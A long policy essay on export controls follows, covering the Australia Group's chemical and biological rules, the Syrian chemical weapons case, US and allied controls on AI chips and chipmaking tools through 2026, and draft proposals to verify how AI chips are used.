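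Under the no-undercut rule in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a member may license an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused only after consulting that member. An export is essentially identical if it is the same chemical or microbe, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee (the party due to receive the goods). The duty to consult ends when the refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it.

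In June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, the group adopted its first formal guidelines. It also lowered the size threshold for licensing fermenter exports from 100 litres to 20, presumably because terrorists would need less capacity than an army. The guidelines included a catch-all control, which no other supplier group had yet required of its members. If a government tells an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who already knows this about an item must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

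The supply of the Libyan plant at Rabta shows why lists were not enough. Pipes, cooling equipment and a power station were too ordinary to list, but a government that knew where they were going could have stopped them under a catch-all rule. The guidelines also say that governments should not let exporters defeat the controls by selling a complete plant, of any size, designed to make a weapon agent or a listed precursor.

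Catch-all controls work less evenly than lists, because they depend on what the exporter knew. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, found that some countries had to prove an exporter knew for certain that an item would support a weapons programme, while others, including the United States, had to prove only that the exporter suspected it. American officials found such cases hard to detect and prosecute even under the easier standard.

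The 2002 reforms also extended controls to intangible transfers. Emailing the drawings for a listed fermenter to a foreign customer, or teaching the customer how to build one, may now require a licence, just as exporting the fermenter does. Customs officers never see these transfers, so governments depend heavily on companies and universities to recognise controlled knowledge and apply for a licence. Brockmann reports that governments still differ over how to treat controlled technology stored in the cloud. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the nuclear group have published extensive advice on implementing their controls, but the Australia Group publishes very little beyond a US-written handbook to its lists.

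### One refused sale, step by step

Suppose a trading company in a country outside the group orders a 300-litre fermenter from a Dutch manufacturer and names a veterinary vaccine institute as the final user. The manufacturer applies for a licence because the fermenter is well above the 20-litre threshold. Dutch officials look at the institute's past purchases, the trading company's record, the export controls of the countries along the route and the risk that the fermenter will be diverted. They also want assurance that nobody will re-export it without permission. They find that the institute has no building that could house the fermenter and that its managers give conflicting accounts of the order. The officials conclude that the risk of diversion is significant and refuse the licence.

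The Dutch government notifies the chair in Canberra of its refusal, and the notice goes to the other members. Some weeks later the same trading company asks a Swiss manufacturer for a 250-litre fermenter for the same institute. A Swiss licensing officer searches the notices and finds the Dutch refusal. The machine is slightly smaller, but its specifications are similar and the consignee is the same, so Switzerland has to consult the Netherlands before approving the sale.

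The Dutch officials explain their reasons as far as they can without exposing an intelligence source. If Switzerland has no better information, it will probably refuse too. But if the institute has since finished a new production hall and Swiss diplomats have visited it, Switzerland may grant the licence over Dutch objections, because the rule requires consultation but leaves the decision to the second supplier.

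The buyer has several ways around this. It can set up a new company as consignee, so that the second order no longer matches the first on paper. It can ask for several 15-litre fermenters, which are not on the list. A member could refuse those under its catch-all rule, and the guidelines encourage members to share information about such refusals. But the no-undercut rule does not cover them, so another member could approve the order without consulting anyone. The buyer can also go to a manufacturer in a country outside the group.

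The procedure also fails if the second supplier never learns of the first refusal. GAO found that from 1996 the United States had refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's lists, for destinations including China, India and Syria, and had reported none of these refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could serve as precursors. The State Department replied that it did not have to report the refusals because it had made them for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons, but the group's secretariat disagreed.

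Other governments also left gaps in their reporting. In each of the four supplier groups, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had nothing to report, but Australia, France and Japan were among the countries that informally discouraged applications they expected to refuse. This reduced paperwork but left other members without a warning. The Australia Group still circulated its notices on paper once a week, while the nuclear group sent them electronically in about two days. The chair of one group told the auditors that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another source.

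The auditors could not tell how often Australia Group members broke the no-undercut rule, because members did not report the licences they approved. In the example, the Netherlands might never learn that a Swiss fermenter had reached the institute. One American official said that members policed themselves and that the rule depended on trust. The audit is now 24 years old, and the group adopted new information-sharing procedures in 2003. No comparable outside audit has shown how well those procedures work.

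### How the group runs

The Australia Group's lists cover chemical precursors, chemical plants and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Members required export licences for 50 chemicals in 1991, 63 in 2005 and 89 by 2026. The group can also remove items, and it publishes the factors its experts consider when reviewing entries.

Australia has chaired the group throughout, with a small secretariat in its foreign ministry. All members meet once a year in a plenary, usually in Paris, and take policy decisions by consensus. Much of the work happens in smaller meetings around it:

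- The Implementation Meeting brings together licensing and policy officials and settles most changes to the lists, usually without needing the plenary's approval.
- The Enforcement Exchange is for customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers, who compare cases of illegal buying.
- The New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting discusses scientific developments that may call for new controls.
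- The Information Exchange covers particular countries and trends in how weapons programmes obtain supplies.

A member usually hosts one more meeting between plenaries. The Czech Republic did so in Prague in January 2026, and Slovakia has offered to host the next. Members can also change a list between meetings by a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline and members adopt it if nobody objects. A government with no strong view can therefore let a proposal pass by doing nothing.

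Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other three supplier groups. Its permanent chair helps, because the same officials can follow a project for more than one year. Russia's absence probably helps more, since Russian vetoes have blocked new entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Even so, although its members mostly agree, the Australia Group had gone ten years without a major reform by 2025.

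After each plenary, the chair also issues the statement in its own name. In practice members have always agreed on the text, but issuing it this way leaves more room to name particular countries. The 2026 statement lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose activities worried members.

### From 15 members to 42

| Years | States that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The 15 founders, Spain and Portugal | 17 |
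| 1986–1990 | Austria, Norway, Switzerland | 20 |
| 1991–1995 | Argentina, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Iceland, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden | 29 |
| 1996–2001 | South Korea, Cyprus, Turkey, Bulgaria | 33 |
| 2004–2007 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Ukraine, Croatia | 40 |
| 2013–2018 | Mexico, India | 42 |

The European Union is also a full participant. Much of the growth came from the EU's enlargement. Only nine of the 42 states lie outside Europe, counting Turkey and Cyprus as European, and none is in Africa.

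To join the Australia Group, a state must belong to both the chemical and biological weapons conventions and make, export or tranship items on the group's control lists. It also needs working controls on every listed item, penalties it is willing to enforce, and a confidential channel for exchanging information about refused exports. The state first sends the chair an expression of interest. Proceedings open only if no member objects, so that governments do not prepare long applications that have no chance of success. Members then examine the state's laws and question its government, and they must agree by consensus to admit it.

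Mexico and India were notable additions because both had argued with the group's founders during the chemical weapons talks. India had also been subject to export controls, as the American refusals show. It joined the Australia Group in 2018, after joining the missile group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. China has opposed Indian membership of the nuclear group, where it has a vote, but could not block India from the other three because it does not belong to them.

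Since 2014, a state outside the group has also been able to become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the guidelines and lists. It needs no approval, and the group does not check whether it complies. Kazakhstan became the first adherent in 2015. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to become one but had not formally done so by mid-2025. Albania and Montenegro became the second and third later that year. Both are candidates to join the EU and will eventually have to apply its control list, so their declarations probably committed them to little extra.

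Adherents follow the rules without a vote on them, and some governments see the status as second-class membership. The main benefits are briefings and help putting the controls into practice. Singapore and the Philippines have not become adherents, although Brockmann says their controls are already good enough for adherence or possibly membership.

### How the lists reached everyone else

The Australia Group's control lists have spread much further than its membership. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, was the first international legal requirement for every state to have export controls covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members. The Council's main concern was that terrorists might obtain these weapons. Investigators were also uncovering the Pakistani engineer A.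 Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology at the time.

The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but does not oblige states to use the Australia Group's lists. Since 2004, the EU, the United States and others have paid for programmes that help governments draft export laws and train officials. Most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists, which saves them from writing their own.

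Many countries copy the EU's list, which merges those of all four supplier groups, so they don't have to reconcile the lists themselves. A decision by the Australia Group's experts in Paris can therefore become law in a country that has never attended a meeting. Adoption may be slow. In 2002 GAO found that some members of the supplier groups needed up to a year to adopt agreed changes, which gave buyers time to look for a country that had not yet done so.

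### The charge that the group is a cartel

The dispute over export controls continued after the chemical weapons talks ended. According to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, many developing countries came to see the group's work during the 1990s and 2000s as incompatible with the disarmament aims of the chemical and biological treaties. Both treaties also provide for cooperation among their members in peaceful science and trade. Critics describe the group as a secret, exclusive cartel.

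China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Every member of the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. India abstained each time, and Argentina switched from abstaining to voting against in 2024. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. Countries with other grievances, such as unilateral sanctions and particular licence refusals, also supported the resolutions, so the votes reflect more than hostility to the Australia Group.

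The group's standard answer is that its controls make trade easier. The Australia Group (2024) said that it did not hinder legitimate trade and helped to create the confidence that sensitive trade needs. A manufacturer will be more willing to sell a fermenter abroad if a licensing office has checked the buyer. In older publications, the group also argued that its measures affected sales to only a few countries and that it did not intend them to favour its members' industries.

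The Australia Group gives its members an advantage, though it is not a cartel in the economic sense, because members do not fix prices or divide up markets, and when one refuses an export, its own company loses a sale. The group's guidelines allow faster licensing for destinations with an excellent record, which in practice are often other members, so a manufacturer in Indonesia or Brazil may wait longer for the same part than a competitor in Belgium. Critics also fairly point out that the group promised in August 1992 to work towards lifting its controls on countries that complied with the chemical weapons treaty, yet its list of precursors has grown by more than three-quarters since then.

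Evidence on how the controls affect trade is limited. Brockmann points to a growing body of research, including work by Pryor and Preble, which suggests that countries gain economically when they adopt comprehensive export controls, because suppliers trust them more with advanced technology. That supports the group's claim about confidence. However, countries usually adopt such controls when they are already expanding their high-technology trade, so it is hard to tell whether the controls cause the gains. The research also concerns countries that adopt controls, whereas the complaint comes largely from buyers subject to other countries' controls.

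Most member countries rarely refuse exports. By 2002, members of all four supplier groups had notified one another of 951 refusals, two-thirds of which came from three countries. But this count leaves out orders that companies turned down themselves, applications that officials discouraged, and projects that were delayed but still went ahead.

### What the chemical treaty achieved

The Australia Group's best argument for keeping controls on exports to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that some of them have cheated. Even so, by July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared, most of it Russian and American, and the OPCW had verified the destruction.

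Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

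The declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the inspectors identified 26 gaps and contradictions in it. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agent and munitions. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind three attacks in March 2017 and to settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and the other members suspended several of its rights in April 2021. The inspectors had shown that Syria's account was inconsistent, but they could not find what was missing while the government was obstructing them.

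That changed when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and the OPCW received information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. By late May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 locations. They took samples from rotting, buried barrels, and designated laboratories found chemical warfare agent in the samples. At another site, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the inspectors learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

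In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the find a "momentous discovery". The find followed the new government's pledge to help settle the open questions (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). It is a success for the inspectors, but it means that Syria kept chemical weapons for more than twelve years after joining a treaty that banned them.

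The treaty lets members demand a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but no member did so in Syria. No challenge inspection appears to have taken place anywhere since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members may have feared revealing their intelligence, or having inspectors find nothing at the site they named. In Syria they also had other tools, including special teams that investigated attacks and checked the country's declaration. So far, a government planning to cheat has had little reason to fear a challenge inspection.

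Other violations involved amounts so small that the treaty's routine inspections were unlikely to catch them. An assassin needs far less nerve agent than the 100 grams a year that a laboratory may make without declaring it. In 2018, the year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same kind of agent.

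According to the Australia Group, three successive OPCW reports confirmed that riot control agents were used on the battlefield in Ukraine. The group has also raised the alleged use of chloropicrin there. The treaty bans riot control agents in war but lets police forces keep them, so an army can obtain them without a secret factory. Export controls are also of limited use here, because a country with a large chemical industry can make its own.

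### Do export controls slow weapons programmes?

Export controls did not prevent Syria from building its chemical arsenal, which it declared 28 years after the Australia Group was founded. They also could not have stopped the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Japan was a founding member of the group, but the sect bought chemicals inside the country, and export licences do not apply to domestic sales.

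It is more plausible that controls make weapons slower and more expensive to acquire. Experts whom GAO consulted credited the Australia Group with cutting off some sources of supply and said that some countries had given up seeking chemical weapons as a result. A State Department official said that the four groups had forced weapons programmes to use elaborate buying networks and older, less effective technology. These are informed opinions, some from governments that run the controls, and they do not include estimates of the years lost or the extra money spent.

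The auditors concluded that nobody could credit such results to the supplier groups alone, because governments were also using treaties, sanctions, diplomacy and intelligence. They found that the US government had no agreed criteria for judging whether the groups worked. Officials had suggested several, such as how quickly members told each other about exports they had refused and how well they adapted their control lists. They also suggested treating criticism from countries seeking weapons as a sign of success, although a group could attract such criticism without stopping any shipments.

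Better records would help only in part, because they would not show purchases that buyers never attempted. A fall in refusals could mean that weapons programmes have given up or found suppliers outside the group, and a rise could mean that officials are more alert or that more buyers are trying. The number of countries with chemical weapons programmes has fallen since 1985, but in that time the Cold War also ended and nearly every country joined a treaty banning chemical weapons. Individual cases are more informative, such as Iran's failure to get a pesticide plant from Dutch, Swiss or Italian companies. Even in that case, American pressure was much of the reason, and it is uncertain whether Iran would have used the plant for weapons.

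The best evidence may come from the programmes' own files, which could show which suppliers refused, what substitutes cost and how long production was delayed. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents. In March they supplied another three, containing more than 7,500 pages, and inspectors found thousands more pages in May. The OPCW is analysing the papers to establish what weapons Syria had. If the papers include purchasing records, they could also show what Syria tried and failed to buy.

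## 2018 to 2026: export controls on AI chips

A 20-litre fermenter holds as many bacteria today as it did in 2002, when the Australia Group began controlling that size, but computers have become much more powerful. The United States was already licensing exports of fast computers during the Cold War, and in 2006 it had to replace its formula for measuring their performance. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2006), the government's official journal, the old formula could not properly distinguish machines built from cheap, widely sold processors from specially ordered supercomputers, which mattered more for security. In 2015 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for computers and chipmaking equipment, raised the threshold under the new formula, presumably because ordinary machines were catching up with it again.

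Since 2018 the United States has steadily tightened its controls on exports of advanced chip technology to China. According to SIPRI, it wants to keep American technology out of China's armed forces and to keep the United States ahead. The Australia Group also tries to keep technology out of weapons, but it has never aimed to protect one country's lead over another.

The American licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the first rule aimed at AI chips in October 2022. The rule required licences for certain advanced chips, computers containing them, and some goods meant for supercomputers in China (BIS 2022).

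### How a list defines an AI chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula that decides whether a chip is on the American list:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed at multiplying two numbers and adding a third, in trillions of these steps per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The formula doubles MacTOPS because data sheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

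A data-centre chip is in the most restricted category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without the density test, a company could split a powerful design into several small chips, each scoring under 4,800, and the buyer could wire them together. A less restricted category starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

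*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its rules in 2023, and the H20's commonly listed speed is 148 trillion. Both chips use a piece of silicon measuring about 814 square millimetres.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 989.5 trillion | 148 trillion |
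| Total processing performance | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | Most restricted category | Below both categories |

The H20 falls about 1 per cent below the score required for one version of the lower category and about 9 per cent below the density required for the other. Nvidia evidently designed it that way. A chip company can redesign its product to fit the rule, whereas thiodiglycol is the same molecule whoever makes it. The 2022 version of the entry also tested how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. The October 2023 rule (Federal Register 2023) replaced that version of the entry with simpler criteria.

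A government can also require a licence for a chip below the thresholds, much as it would under a catch-all control. The United States required one for the H20 in 2025 and later reversed the decision (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

### Why Dutch and Japanese machines matter

A country that cannot buy the best chips can try to make them, but it needs very specialised machines. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Japan's Nikon is its only rival for the best of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, competes with American companies in machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the Chinese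 technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but China has no comparable lithography machine.

The common control list already covered extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping one to China since 2019. The best deep ultraviolet machines fell just outside the list. An IT distributor's copy of it, Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, covers machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. To estimate the smallest feature, an exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres and have water between the lens and the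 silicon, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their smallest feature is therefore 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so these "immersion" machines meet neither condition. Chipmakers can still use them to make much finer circuits by printing one layer in several passes.

### How the two governments came to align

In October 2022 the United States also stopped its own companies from supplying equipment to China's most advanced chip plants. If ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan kept selling, American companies would lose orders and China would still get many of the machines. Governments had faced the same problem in 1984, when each controlled exports of a different set of chemical weapons precursors.

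American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023 on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither country's rule named China, although both governments knew the rules would affect Chinese customers most.

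Washington had a strong bargaining position because it could try to control the machines itself. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. A separate rule extends that claim to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. In October 2023 Washington reduced that share to zero for some older immersion machines going to advanced Chinese plants. ASML then needed an American licence for machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to control.

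The Netherlands put those older machines on its own control list in September 2024, so ASML could again apply to the Dutch government for export licences. In effect, the government recovered its authority over these exports by adopting the American position. It added some measuring and inspection equipment to the list in April 2025, and Japan also extended its controls. When the United States claimed authority over more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

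American controls still differ from Dutch and Japanese ones on servicing. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers may not maintain their machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, including machines they can no longer sell there. Engineers stationed at the plants constantly replace parts and recalibrate equipment, and this work can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. The ability to withhold servicing gives governments leverage that the Australia Group has never had, because a chemical company has nothing left to withhold once it has delivered the chemicals.

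### Russia's veto and the matching lists

Countries would usually have agreed on such entries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where technical experts work on a proposal for months but any member can veto it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most of the other members imposed sanctions on it, and Russia had little reason to help them write controls that would also apply to Russia. SIPRI reports that several major proposals have failed since then, but that agreement was often slow even without a Russian veto.

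Spain copied blocked proposals into national law in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada were among those that followed in 2024. In September 2024, the United States gave governments an incentive to do the same, with a rule that made it easier to license American technology to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items (Federal Register, 2024).

When European Union member states kept separate national control lists, buyers could turn to the member with the weakest controls. EU law partly addressed this by letting one member require a licence on the basis of another's list. The September 2025 update then added the blocked entries to the common list, so that all members control them. Countries outside the EU that copy its list will probably adopt some of these entries.

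This arrangement can be much faster than a supplier group. A few governments with the relevant companies can agree on a text without Russia's consent, and each can adopt it within months. But these governments have no equivalent of the Australia Group's no-undercut rule. If the United States refuses to allow the export of an etching machine, Japan has no obligation to consult Washington before approving the same sale. Wassenaar would fill only part of this gap, because its members report some refusals but have no general duty to consult. The gap matters little for extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML can supply, but more for etching and deposition machines, where American and Japanese companies compete for the same customers.

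Matching lists also have less legitimacy than a Wassenaar entry, which has the consent of 42 governments, including Russia's, and a stated purpose that does not depend on the buyer. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular states, or serving only strategic interests, can damage the standing of export controls in general. It also notes that proposals to replace the existing groups have gained little support.

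According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and "significantly curtailed" contact with foreign governments. The matching lists depend on informal contact between officials, so this probably hurts them more than it would hurt the Australia Group, which has a permanent chair and regular meetings.

### Washington changes its terms

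On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a law-firm article on JD Supra. The chip scores more than three times the listing threshold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials now review applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chips score below 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory speed.

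Some of the conditions resemble ordinary dual-use licensing. The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Others protect American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to users in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and both its headquarters and the testing must be in the United States. The OPCW, by contrast, spreads its testing across laboratories in many countries.

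The change also weakened the American case for asking allies to give up sales. The Dutch could fairly ask why ASML should stop servicing machines in China when Nvidia could sell advanced chips there.

Washington tightened other rules in November 2026, when BIS (2026) announced controls on renting chips through data centres outside China, which licences for physical shipments had not covered. Data centres need a licence if they use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned customers there are exempt.

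A non-proliferation rule could well cover countries where goods change hands, as Antwerp's role in the Rabta affair shows. But American politicians described a different aim for the Commerce rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

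### China answers with its own licences

Since 2023 China has required export licences for a growing range of critical minerals and the technology for processing them. SIPRI describes the controls as retaliation, at first for restrictions on technology and later for American tariffs. China has also used export controls against Japan, after the Japanese prime minister spoke about Taiwan, and against European companies. China said the European measures were a response to arms sales to Taiwan, but they came a day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese companies.

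Chinese officials justify the controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, much as American officials justify theirs. SIPRI accepts China's right to control exports but notes that the new controls go far beyond what the supplier groups have agreed. The controls have given Beijing a detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on Chinese materials. Any licensing system produces this kind of information, since applicants have to name their customers, but the information is much more valuable to a government looking for ways to retaliate.

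In April 2026 China's government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the state-run People's Daily Online. A Dutch or Japanese maker of chipmaking tools could therefore risk American penalties if it served a Chinese plant and Chinese retaliation if it stopped.

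### The MATCH Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to make allied controls as strict as American ones. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the act would stop the sale of critical chipmaking tools, including immersion lithography machines, to advanced plants in China and the servicing of those tools there. Plants under American or allied control would be exempt.

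The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give American officials 90 days to identify the equipment and plants that warrant controls, while they negotiated with supplier countries. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls after 240 days, the United States would extend its own to that ally's exports. A foreign machine could fall under U.S. authority if it contained even a trace of controlled American content. An ally could regain control by complying, but the United States would reimpose its rules if the ally later relaxed its licensing. The officials could extend the deadline once, by 60 days, and the law would expire after five years. ChinaTalk and EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) give the deadline as 150 days, which presumably comes from another version of the bill.

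The MATCH Act addresses the problem that the no-undercut rule was meant to solve. The rule leaves the decision to the second supplier, but the bill would accept an ally's decision only if it matched that of the United States.

ChinaTalk argues that the ban on servicing would have the greatest effect. It reports that some experts expect the affected machines to fail within a year, but it is skeptical. Most of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese and could work for someone else, and local companies could supply some of the parts. Lithography would be hardest to replace.

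The United States has tried to compel allies before, in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because Washington has negotiated for years and the allies stand to lose money rather than energy supplies. The Netherlands and Japan have also tolerated some American enforcement against smuggling.

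Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. According to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the advocacy group American Compass, which supports it. Supporters then attached a version to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of the year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the text too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the measure.

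### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried a broader coalition. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (Socialist Voice, *Pax Silica*, 2026). The declaration's subjects range from minerals and chips to data centres and AI models. Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026, including the EU, which joined in June after France initially objected.

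In November 2026 ten countries, including India, signed another document, the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as an agreement to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

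Supplier groups also began with loose commitments, but the Australia Group had a shared list of five chemicals within months of Australia's proposal. After a year, Pax Silica has neither a control list nor a no-undercut rule. Membership gives limited protection from American controls. The United States put Singapore, one of the first signatories, under the new chip licensing rule in November.

Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would tell governments that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent it. The Australia Group, by contrast, has never needed such a condition, and its members belong to many other organisations that disagree with the Group.

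### Would an Australia Group for chips work?

Chips suit a supplier group better than chemicals do in several ways. Dozens of countries can make precursors, but only a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make the critical machines for producing chips. A handful of companies, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, make the most advanced chips. The goods are physical, expensive and easy to identify by model. A chip plant is too large to hide in a single room and needs regular deliveries of parts. The Netherlands and Japan also have critical goods they can refuse to export, which most countries seeking a role in AI do not.

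The control list, denial notifications and the no-undercut rule could all be adapted for AI chips. Governments would have to revise the list more often than one for fermenters, and they would still have to deal with remote use and with what happens to chips after delivery. Including Taiwan would be difficult because it belongs to none of the four groups and many governments avoid official agreements with it, but officials could exchange denial notifications without a treaty.

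Governments would find it much harder to agree on the purpose of the controls. Those that met in Brussels in 1985 already agreed that Iraq should be denied mustard gas, and a 1925 treaty banned its use in war. No treaty bans powerful chips, and most of their users are civilian. The United States has defended its controls as protection against military use and as a way to stay ahead, and since 2025 it has also treated them as something it can relax for a fee. A Dutch licensing officer can judge whether a vaccine institute is genuine, but would find it much harder to judge whether a sale would help China catch up too quickly. That judgment also depends on a goal that the Dutch government may not share.

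Chip controls also put more trade at risk. Refusing a few suspicious buyers of precursors cost most Australia Group members little, whereas China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. Australia could convene the group partly because it had little trade to lose and no chemical weapons of its own to protect. The governments with the most influence over chips have a lot of trade to lose, and the United States, which is pressing hardest for controls, has the leading AI companies.

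## 2023 to 2026: proposals to verify the use of AI chips

An export licence determines who may receive a chip, but the buyer can run anything on it. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would need to check how the others were using their chips, which is closer to the OPCW's work than to the Australia Group's. No such agreement exists, but researchers have designed checks for one since 2023. American officials could use some of these checks to catch chip smugglers before any agreement is reached.

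### What inspectors would have to establish

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. It proposes a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The ban's threshold is low enough to have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, some of which would ban training only above 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

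The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200. If training runs at 40 per cent of that speed, one chip performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a month. Sixteen chips would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks, and a thousand would reach the level at which training is banned in a month.

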